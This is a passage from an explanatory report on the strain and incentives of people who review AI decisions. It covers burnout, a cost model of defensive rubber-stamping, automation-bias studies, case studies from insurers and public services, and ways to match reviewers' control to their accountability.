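Other results distinguish more clearly between overseeing AI and using it. According to a summary of the study by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, work that required a lot of direct monitoring took up to 14 percent more mental effort. It was also associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that people were more fatigued if they thought their company expected more output because of AI, and less fatigued if their managers made time for questions. These results fit the older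 research on demands and support.

The newsletter article *AI Brain Fry* reports that 34 percent of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those with brain fry also reported making more major errors. But all of these answers come from the same survey, so general unhappiness at work could explain them.

ITPro reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 percent, and affected 18 percent of software developers and about 9 percent of managers. It was least common in legal work. If accountability were the main cause, one might expect a higher rate among lawyers, because they are personally responsible for what they file. But they may have used AI less or had more freedom to ignore it.

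Two of the researchers told Axios that brain fry differs from burnout, which develops from chronic stress. Their data support the distinction, because workers who used AI to cut down on routine tasks reported less burnout. Someone could therefore be less burnt out since starting to use AI and still have a foggy head after an afternoon of checking its output. A survey that measured only one of the two could mislead an employer about how reviewers are doing.

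### The missing study

The table shows what each project measured. "Interviews" means the subject came up in conversation but the researchers did not measure it on a scale.

| Study | People | Duration | Demands | Control | Accountability | Exhaustion | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | 8 tutors | Three months | Task load | Autonomy and mastery | No | No | No |
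| Lee and colleagues | 16 workers | One interview each | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | No | No |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers | One interview each | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | No | No |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 42 hospital staff | One year | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | No | No |
| Glean | 6,000 office workers | One survey | Hours spent | Not reported | Not reported | Feeling worn out by AI | Not reported |
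| BCG | 1,488 workers | One survey | Oversight and workload | Not reported | Not reported | Mental fatigue and burnout | Yes |

None of these studies followed reviewers over time with both a validated burnout scale and a measure of their authority. The tutor study came closest by repeating its questionnaires, and the hospital study by its length. Faas and colleagues write that most experiments on oversight are short, take place in laboratories and cover only some features of the work. They call for larger, longer studies.

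The missing study would follow people in several organisations for two years from when they start reviewing AI decisions, with a survey every six months. Each survey would include an established questionnaire such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which scores the three parts of burnout separately. It would also cover whether reviewers can reject a decision, take longer over a case or have the system stopped, and what they expect to happen if they miss an error. Separate questions would cover workload and unclear instructions, the main rival explanations for strain.

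The researchers would need more than questionnaires, because a reviewer who has stopped checking may feel better than one who still tries. They would also need records of how long people spend on each case and whether they open the file. They could insert a few cases with known errors, if someone removed them before they could harm anyone. They would also have to keep in touch with people who quit, or the most exhausted reviewers would be missing from the results.

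Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that within a year 20 percent of reviewers with good control became exhausted, compared with 29 percent of those with little control. These are the same invented rates that illustrated the review by Aronsson and colleagues. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. They would need roughly 2,900 people in all to test whether low control does more harm to people who are also highly accountable, if low control raised the exhaustion rate by nine percentage points more among those people than among others. They would need fewer people for either test if they compared average burnout scores instead of counting who passes a threshold.

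Researchers could question people who oversee hiring software before the EU AI Act's oversight duties start to apply in December 2027, and again a year later. Some employers will probably give their reviewers real power to stop a decision, while others will change little beyond the paperwork. Comparing the two groups would give the best evidence so far on whether authority protects people from burnout.

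## When does fear of blame lead reviewers to approve without checking?

Fear of blame leads a nurse to approve a doubtful drug recommendation only when refusing would be worse for her. Refusing could be worse because the hospital may blame her for the delay if the patient needed the drug, and because she has to write down her reasons only when she refuses.

### A model of the decision

Let *q* be the probability, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *a* be the blame she expects for approving a wrong recommendation, *o* the blame for overriding a right one, and *c* the cost of justifying an override, which she pays whether or not she turns out to be right. Her expected costs are

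approving: *qa*

overriding: (1 − *q*)*o* + *c*

Overriding costs her less only if

*q* > (*o* + *c*) / (*a* + *o*)

The table applies this to two invented hospitals. Ashby mainly punishes needless refusals, and Brook mainly punishes harmful approvals.

| Hospital | *a* | *o* | *c* | The nurse overrides if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Brook | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3/8 |

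A nurse who thinks a drug is 60 percent likely to be wrong refuses it at Brook but approves it at Ashby. Her approval at Ashby is defensive rubber-stamping, and she has little reason to open the patient's file there because she would approve the drug unless the file made her nearly certain of an error.

At Brook, the nurse refuses some drugs that are probably right. That may be good practice, because a nurse should refuse even a drug that is much more likely to be right than wrong if the wrong drug could kill and a delay would only be a nuisance. Fear of blame does damage when the blame for approving a wrong drug and for refusing a right one is out of proportion to the harm those mistakes cause.

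If Brook lets her refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist, and each referral counts as a loss of 1.5 for her, she will refer every case where *q* lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The pharmacist may then have a longer queue than she does.

If *c*, the burden of justifying an override, is larger than *a*, the threshold is above 1, and she never overrides the chatbot, even when she is certain that it is wrong. This could happen where nobody traces bad approvals but every refusal needs a written report.

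### When she cannot tell good advice from bad

Now suppose the chatbot errs in 3 percent of cases and nothing on the nurse's screen shows which ones. Then *q* is 0.03 for every patient, far below both thresholds. She therefore approves everything at both Brook and Ashby, even if she isn't afraid to refuse, and three wrong recommendations in every hundred get through.

No amount of blame would make the reviewer refuse only the bad recommendations. If the other numbers at Brook stayed the same, she would override nothing until the blame for a wrong approval exceeded 98. Above that, she would override everything, including the 97 recommendations in every hundred that were right.

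The result changes if the patient's file would reveal an error and she has access to it. Let *e* be the effort of reading the file. If she approves without reading, her expected cost is 0.03*a*. If she reads every file and overrides only the errors, it is *e* + 0.03*c*. Reading is worthwhile for her only if

*e* < 0.03(*a* − *c*)

The right-hand side, the benefit of reading, is 0.03 at Ashby and 0.15 at Brook. If the effort of reading a file is 0.1, she reads at Brook and not at Ashby, so punishing missed errors can encourage checking. If a tight quota raises the effort to 0.5, she reads at neither. A rule that seems to affect only refusals can also discourage reading. If the hospital asks for longer justifications and *c* rises from 1 to 3, the benefit of reading at Brook falls to 0.09, and she stops reading there even if the effort is still 0.1.

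The file helps because it is evidence from outside the chatbot, but the chatbot's own explanation may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept both its correct and incorrect recommendations.

### Does accountability make people check?

Psychologists have studied this mostly with simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

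Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below its actual 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain these errors well. Relying on the aid was also reasonable overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, five more than those without it.

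In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a later experiment with a similar task, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students they would have to answer for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This is what the model predicts for Brook. The students could check the gauges at a glance, and nobody would blame them for disagreeing with the aid.

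The result did not clearly extend to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying every working day. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable.

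The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. As Hall and colleagues summarise it, accountability tends to improve judgement when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. They then look for flaws in their own reasoning to avoid appearing foolish. When they know what the audience wants, they often save effort by choosing whatever is easiest to defend. If they decide first and only then learn that they are accountable, they tend to look for ways to justify what they did.

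In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify their earlier statements or actions. He said most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

A nurse's working conditions meet few of these requirements. She knows that her manager wants a short queue, and she can easily defend an approval by pointing to the chatbot's recommendation. She may also have approved two hundred similar recommendations this month. Refusing one now could make people ask whether the others were wrong, so she has a reason to keep approving. The students in Skitka's experiments had no manager who preferred one answer and no past approvals to protect.

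Accountability could also make people rely on an algorithm less. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people examine advice more critically when they are more accountable, and may then hold known flaws against an algorithm more than against a human adviser. This might lead the nurse to refuse more often if her superiors were equally suspicious of the chatbot.

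Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias because participants have nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks like their own work. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, but they also knew much less about the subject than the experts did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

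A 2026 experiment points to a problem when people feel less accountable. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference.

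BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers whose organisations already had "AI employees" found 18 percent fewer errors when they believed that an AI, Alex-3, had written the documents. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy puts the drop in their checking at 16 percent. These managers also held themselves less accountable by 9 percentage points, held the AI more accountable by 8, and asked more often for someone else to review the documents.

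These managers checked less while feeling less accountable, which doesn't fit well with the idea that accountability itself causes rubber-stamping. But the effect appeared in one subgroup and not overall, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The label may also have changed both how much the managers checked and how accountable they felt, without one causing the other.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

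Reviewers can miss errors even when they have nothing to fear from disagreeing. On 13 November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published the randomised trial *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians in the trial classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and zero.

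The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 remarked without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. In the last stage, where the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, the AI was wrong every time, so the physicians must have gone against it in more than half of the cases to score 58 percent, but they did not do so reliably.

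The first stage is as much of a problem for human oversight, because a physician who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 90 percent, compared with the 81 percent physicians scored using their own judgement. Accepting every answer would have been the best policy at that stage, but it became the worst by the end, and most of the physicians did not notice the change.

One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing, but this did not improve their performance. They scored 52 percent in the last stage, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. An independent first reading may protect a radiologist in front of a jury, as the malpractice experiments suggested, without helping her catch more errors.

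The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely. Neely doubts that a claims assessor who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That seems right for subtle errors, but an assessor who sees the consequences of her decisions might notice a total failure sooner.

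### Defensive decisions in organisations

People made defensive decisions long before AI. *C. Y. A.* (Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer, 2019) surveyed 950 managers in a large public administration. It counted a decision as defensive if a manager passed over the option they thought best for the organisation to protect themselves. The managers estimated that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive. They had no algorithm to follow, so the survey shows only that fear of blame can override people's own judgement in ordinary office work.

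In medicine, the same fear often leads to extra checks. For *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania. Ninety-three percent said they practised defensive medicine, most commonly by ordering tests or referring patients to other doctors. Their conditions were more like Brook's than Ashby's, because a patient may sue over a missed cancer but seldom over an unnecessary scan, and an insurer usually pays for the scan.

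A reviewer who fears blame will therefore probably do whatever her employer makes easiest. She will tend to order a test or consult a specialist if doing so has no downside for her, but she may click "approve" if that is the only easy option.

### Two American insurers

Some employers have reportedly punished disagreement directly. naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for private insurers that cover older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

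In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted, down from 3 percent the year before. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so staff had almost no room for judgement unless they offset longer stays for some patients with shorter ones for others.

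In the model, a penalty for any departure from the prediction works like a high *c*, because staff incur it even when the patient does need longer. Someone with the full medical file and complete confidence in her judgement may still follow the algorithm, and better information would not help her much.

UnitedHealth has said that the algorithm is only a guide and does not decide coverage. Patients' families sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The reporting, which relied on internal documents and former employees, is good evidence of the pressure on staff but cannot show how many went against their own judgement.

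The case of Cigna, another large insurer, looks similar but may have a different explanation. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported it for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A computer system flagged claims for tests and treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

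Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were rubber-stamping, much like the token review that data protection regulators warn about. But the reporting does not show that they were afraid to disagree. They may have had no reason to look, because they were unlikely to face consequences for a wrong denial. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. When *a* is close to zero, checking is hardly worth the effort, even if the employer would not mind an override.

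Cigna said that the system was not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that patients had already received the care in question. The following year, Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told ProPublica that the company tracked how quickly doctors handled other kinds of cases and had threatened to fire her for being slow. Cigna replied that it expected thorough and independent reviews. If her account is accurate, time pressure was also part of the reason.

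### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. About a third fell into the lowest profile and lost access to most programmes. Counsellors interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so at least that many knew they could.

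To change a profile, a counsellor had to spend time typing a justification that the ministry could later inspect. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska see this as one reason for the counsellors' reluctance. The unemployed had no right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had one. Counsellors could avoid both the effort and the record by accepting the result, so this case is probably about as close to the model as a real workplace gets.

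The counsellors also had little time. In 2014, each had an average of 234 unemployed people. The following year, 69 percent of the interviews took no more than four minutes. The counsellor had to fill in the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, which left about 15 seconds for each in a four-minute interview.

Justified trust is a less likely explanation. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. They could have thought it accurate but unhelpful, though that would be an odd view of a tool for deciding who gets help.

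The low override rate also understates how much counsellors disagreed with the software. Counsellors chose how to ask the questions and which of the listed answers to tick. The list of reasons for not finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or poor job-seeking skills instead. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the software would have calculated. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

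A counsellor who disagreed with the software could therefore change its inputs without a justification or a warning. Some counsellors did defer to the software, but others made their own decisions by changing the inputs, and nobody recorded those decisions. Anyone who looked only at the ministry's figures would conclude that the counsellors had nearly always deferred.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year. The court based its decision on how the government had introduced the profiling in law, and did not establish why staff so rarely changed the results.

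### The screeners who disagreed

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewers did go against an algorithm when it was wrong. Call screeners there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, the algorithm has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault made it miscalculate some scores, and neither the screeners nor their managers knew at the time.

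In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the scores the screeners had seen with the correct ones. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

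Needing a supervisor's approval was a burden, but it did not stop the screeners, most likely because they had other information. They had spoken to the caller or read the report, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. Their *q* therefore varied from case to case, whereas the nurse's stays at 3 percent. Missing a child in danger is also among the most heavily blamed mistakes in public service, so a screener has a strong reason to look closely when a low score does not fit what the caller has said.

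The study does not show that the screeners caught most of the errors, or that they felt free to disagree. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers who used the same tool and reported in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) that organisational pressures and incentives also influenced how much the workers relied on it. Still, the Allegheny study is a good reason not to assume that people who work with an algorithm every day will stop using their own judgement.

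### How to tell the explanations apart

A high approval rate is consistent with several explanations, and each predicts something different about what the reviewer thinks and what would help her.

| Explanation | What she privately thinks | What would help her catch more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive rubber-stamping | The recommendation may well be wrong | No penalty for overriding |
| Automation bias | It is right, despite evidence to the contrary in front of her | Drawing her attention to that evidence |
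| Time pressure | She has not had time to form a view | More time for each case |
| Missing information | She has no way of forming a view | Access to the file |
| Justified trust | It is almost certainly right, and it usually is | Very little, since there are few errors to catch |

Reviewers may also approve without checking because of approval fatigue, which some users of AI agents experience. This fatigue probably depends mainly on how many harmless requests a person has already approved.

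The most direct evidence of defensive rubber-stamping would be a reviewer's private opinion. Before reviewers decide on each recommendation, an employer, or better an outside researcher, could ask them to estimate confidentially how likely it is to be wrong. If they regularly approve recommendations they rate as 60 percent likely to be wrong, something is discouraging them from disagreeing. Fear is probably not why they approve a bad recommendation that they rated as only 2 percent likely to be wrong. Being asked may make reviewers think harder, so researchers would need to compare them with reviewers who weren't asked.

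Records of what reviewers opened can also help explain why they approved. A reviewer who had the contradictory evidence on her screen for a minute and still believed the system fits the usual description of automation bias, while one who never opened the file may have been short of time or may have known that she would approve anyway. To separate these last two explanations, a researcher could give one random group of reviewers more time and promise another that no override will count against them.

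The effect of time pressure is hard to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, reports that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others. So a manager who sees fast approvals can't assume that slower ones would be more accurate.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of whether people catch an AI's errors must also measure whether they leave its correct output alone. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 test cases, 10 of them wrong, and overrides two of the wrong ones and one of the right ones. Her employer then removes the penalty for overriding. If she now overrides seven wrong ones and four right ones, she had been keeping well-founded doubts to herself. If she overrides seven wrong ones and 60 right ones, she is rejecting about two thirds of everything and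 has become no better at telling wrong cases from right ones.

More than one explanation can be true of the same reviewer, and they can reinforce each other. A quota leaves less time for checking, and a penalty for overriding gives the reviewer less reason to check. If an employer removes only one of these, the reviewer's behavior may not change, and the employer could wrongly conclude that the one it removed had never mattered.

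### Does burnout lead to rubber-stamping?

The nurse in the model has so far cared only about blame, but a real nurse also cares about her patients. Suppose harming one would add 6 in guilt and distress to the blame of 2 that she would face at Ashby. The example ignores any guilt over a needless refusal. Her total penalty for approving a wrong drug is now 8, and her threshold for overriding falls from 7/8 to 1/2. Reading the file becomes worth up to 0.21 to her instead of 0.03, so she checks even though the hospital gives her almost no reason to.

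Burnout could undo this. Exhaustion would make each file harder to read, and cynicism would make her care less about her patients, which would reduce the 6. If the 6 fell to zero, she would be back at 7/8 and would stop reading files, even though the hospital's rules hadn't changed. On this account, a hospital with bad incentives may depend on its nurses' goodwill without realising it, and the problem would appear only as they burn out.

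The evidence linking burnout to poorer performance comes from work without AI and is stronger for exhaustion than for cynicism. In *Is there a relationship between burnout and objective performance?*, Toon Taris (2006) reviewed 16 studies that did not rely on workers' ratings of their own performance. Exhaustion had a correlation of −0.22 with how well workers did their main job. The results for cynicism were inconclusive. None of this research measured whether people approved things without checking, and an exhausted reviewer might instead read slowly, refuse whatever she does not understand, or call in sick.

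Causation may also run in the other direction. Colin West and colleagues repeatedly surveyed 184 trainee doctors at the Mayo Clinic for *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy* (2006). Those who believed they had made a serious error were more burnt out afterwards, and those who were more burnt out were more likely to report an error later. The doctors reported their own errors, so the pattern may partly reflect harsher self-criticism among people who already felt bad. Still, the repeated surveys make it less likely that burnout is only a cause or only a consequence.

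Rubber-stamping saves effort, unlike an ordinary medical error, so a claims reviewer who stops reading files may become less exhausted but more cynical and less proud of her work. Her overall burnout score could stay the same if the drop in exhaustion offset the other two changes.

The reason for rubber-stamping probably matters too. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it almost impossible. This describes a nurse who approves a suspected error because she is afraid to refuse, but not one with automation bias, who believes the recommendation is right. Surveys fairly consistently find more burnout among nurses with more moral distress, although most questioned each nurse only once.

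So of two reviewers with identical approval records, one could be heading towards burnout and the other towards a comfortable but risky routine. A study that followed reviewers over time could show whether cynicism or the decline in checking comes first. If cynicism comes first, burnout is the more likely cause of the decline. If reviewers stop checking while they are still committed to the work, and become cynical only later, the cause is more likely to be the quota, the penalties or the missing file.

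## How can a reviewer's control be matched to what the reviewer answers for?

An employer can give a reviewer more control or make her answer for less. The hospital could let the nurse open patients' files and pause the chatbot, or it could stop blaming her for errors that no check would have revealed. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, treated control and responsibility for production as distinct features of a factory job, with different effects on strain and performance. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from factories, aviation and hospitals, and only a little from people who review AI.

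### A theory of matching control and accountability

Grote and colleagues' theory, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026, starts from the argument that the same people should have both control and accountability. Who those people are depends on how complex the AI system is and whether it keeps learning while in use.

Grote and colleagues would hold users accountable for the results of a simple system that users can understand and overrule, but only once those users have the means of control. They need time to add their own judgement and an assurance that nobody will punish them for overriding the system. When a system is complex and the developer has frozen it before release, users have partial control at best, and accountability for the results moves to the developer. If the system keeps learning in use, even its developers have only partial control, but they can still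 limit it to conditions they have tested, for instance by restricting face-recognition software to well-lit photographs. Senior managers who push developers beyond what the developers can control should answer for the results.

The nurse's chatbot probably belongs in the middle group. On this theory, its developer should answer for bad recommendations, but the hospital's contract and policy make the nurse answer for them.

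To help organisations reach a better arrangement, Grote and colleagues favour decentralised governance, in which developers, users and their managers agree on the rules together instead of one firm setting them. They also favour negotiations that look for gains on all sides. If the parties treat control and accountability as fixed amounts to be divided, each will try to get as much control and as little accountability as it can. But a developer who makes a system easier to understand may face fewer liability claims, because its users make fewer mistakes. Grote and colleagues expect such agreements to be more likely when the parties share information, try to understand each other's view of the problem and accept that they are all accountable for the risks. In one of their examples, researchers and a public health agency built a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool together and chose a model that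 everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate one.

A developer who has control without accountability may have little to gain from such talks. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often get their way, and hope that a shared norm and regulation will restrain them. But the terms of service for AI coding assistants currently make programmers accountable for checking the output and for indemnifying the provider, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026). The nurse also takes no part in the hospital's negotiations with the developer, and her employer's interests differ from hers on the size of the quota.

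Grote and colleagues collected no new data. Their most directly supported claim is that control makes accountability less stressful, for which they cite the 2006 studies of job autonomy. Nobody has tested their six propositions about AI, which their cases only illustrate. Engineers have begun to adopt the principle anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists "align accountability with actual control" among its rules, but calls the evidence for it directional. That evidence is a framework for human control of AI and interviews with 103 Tesla users.

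### Letting operators fix faults

Toby Wall's group tested the effect of more control by changing real jobs. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990), operators of computer-controlled assembly equipment at first only ran and watched the machines, and engineers dealt with any problems. The researchers called this specialist control and noted that it was the more common arrangement. Under the new arrangement, operator control, the operators handled most problems themselves.

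The machines then stood idle less, especially those most prone to problems. Operators also reported less work pressure and more satisfaction with the work itself, although their duties had grown. Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, relate this to the old work design principle that people should deal with a disturbance where it arises instead of referring it up the hierarchy.

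Giving people more control does not always improve performance as much as expected. A later group of operators had also gained responsibility for managing faults, but performance had fallen short of expectations. Leach, Jackson and Wall (2001), in *Realizing the potential of empowerment*, traced the problem to a lack of feedback. Once operators received specific, timely information about the faults they could correct, the machines ran more of the time, call-outs to engineers fell and kept falling, and expensive mistakes became less likely. The operators' well-being did not suffer. Their motivation did not change, which suggests that they had needed information more than encouragement.

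These are some of the best studies on the subject because they followed real workplaces through a change. But an operator can easily tell when a machine has jammed, and can usually see whether a repair has worked. A nurse checking drug recommendations has a harder task, because a wrong recommendation looks like a right one and the nurse may never hear what happened to the patient. Feedback may therefore matter even more for reviewers than it did for operators, but it is harder to provide.

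### Five characteristics of good oversight work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) started from what overseers wanted. They held four workshops with a total of 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each group had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had already graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The groups then discussed what had gone wrong and drew interfaces that might have helped.

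The researchers sorted the participants' needs into four groups: understanding their role, understanding the AI, contributing something meaningful, and having contact with others. They then matched these needs to SMART, a model of good work that Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight had developed from research on jobs in general. The five characteristics came from SMART, and the researchers used the workshops to help turn them into 12 points for designers to consider.

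| Characteristic | Meaning in oversight work | What it could change for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks that use skill and seem worthwhile | Fewer routine approvals and more difficult cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and getting feedback | Access to the file, a list of the chatbot's known weaknesses, and news of what each override did |
| Autonomous | Choosing when and how to check | Power to set a doubtful case aside or pause the chatbot |
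| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | A pharmacist to consult and time to speak to the patient |
| Tolerable | A manageable load without conflicting duties | More time per case, and a clear instruction on whether speed or care comes first |

The power to pause the chatbot goes beyond Faas and colleagues' definition of autonomy as choice over timing and method. Some of their participants wanted less power and left out buttons for accepting or changing individual grades, because such buttons tempted them to grade everything again. Leaving them out worked for people who were supposed to check a sample. But if the hospital removed the nurse's "approve" button, the chatbot's recommendations would take effect without her, and she would no longer be the final check.

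Having control also did not stop participants from feeling responsible. One lowered some overly generous grades and felt bad that the students lost points. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the checking in their free time or at weekends. The five characteristics do not directly cover what happens to a reviewer after a mistake, so a job could score well on all of them even if the employer dismissed reviewers for errors they could not have found.

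The model draws on decades of research, but the evidence for using it to oversee AI comes from 12 people in a short exercise with nothing at stake. The later trial with eight tutors had mixed success, and Faas and colleagues concluded that a better screen could not make up for the lack of visible change in the AI after people commented. Parker also co-wrote the theory of control and accountability, so the theory and the five characteristics are not entirely independent.

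### Judging how the reviewer decided

A hospital can narrow what the nurse answers for by judging her process instead of the outcome. It would check whether she opened the patient's file and whether her decision fitted what was in it.

In the earlier model of her decision, blame for outcomes gave her little reason to read the file because only 3 percent of recommendations were wrong. Suppose the hospital instead checks one approval in 20 at random and gives her a penalty of 4 if she hasn't read the file. Skipping a file then carries an expected penalty of 4/20, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 effort of reading it, so she reads even though errors are rare. If a tight quota raises that effort to 0.5, she goes back to skipping files, and the hospital punishes her for not having enough time.

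A reviewer who reads the file may still not act on it, especially if every override requires a long report. The checks therefore need to cover her decision as well as her reading, and an override should take no more paperwork than an approval.

The evidence for process accountability comes mainly from experiments without AI. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996) that having to justify their procedure improved some aspects of people's judgement, while answering for outcomes did not help. But Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found this advantage only in simple tasks where people could weigh each piece of evidence separately. It disappeared when the meaning of one piece depended on the others, as is often the case in a patient's file.

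In a much longer experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those who answered for both kept some of each advantage. The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, which reviewers often do not. Outcome accountability may therefore suit the nurse less well than a claims reviewer who hears about every successful appeal.

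Process checks also have weaknesses. A nurse who knows that the software records whether she opens a file may open each for only two seconds. Auditors also tend to judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly, a bias that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). The hospital could reduce both problems by having experienced nurses study a small random sample of files in depth without knowing how the patients fared.

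### Reporting mistakes without punishment

"Just culture" is an approach to errors that developed largely in aviation. EU aviation law describes it as a culture in which staff are not punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. It aims to get people to report mistakes and near misses so that the organisation can fix the causes.

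Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Fear of punishment had evidently kept a lot of information from managers. These figures do not measure accidents, so they do not show that flying became safer.

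Mersey Care, an NHS health trust around Liverpool, adopted a related approach in 2016. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) reported in *Restorative Just Culture* that suspensions and dismissals fell afterwards and reports of adverse events rose. They estimated savings of about 2 percent of labour costs. The study had no comparison group, the trust was making other improvements at the same time, and one of the researchers, Sidney Dekker, is a prominent advocate of the approach.

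Reviewers could report what an approval log does not contain, such as "I approved the last thirty without reading because the queue had reached 400." These reports would help little unless someone who read them could change the queue.

To decide whether a mistake was blameworthy, investigators often ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in the same situation. If other nurses who saw the same screen and had the same minute to check it would also have approved the drug, the problem lies in the job. The question is less helpful when everyone has time to check but nobody does, because it would excuse a whole department for a shared bad habit. A just culture binds only the employer, not the nurse's professional regulator or a court.

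### A manager who answers for the system

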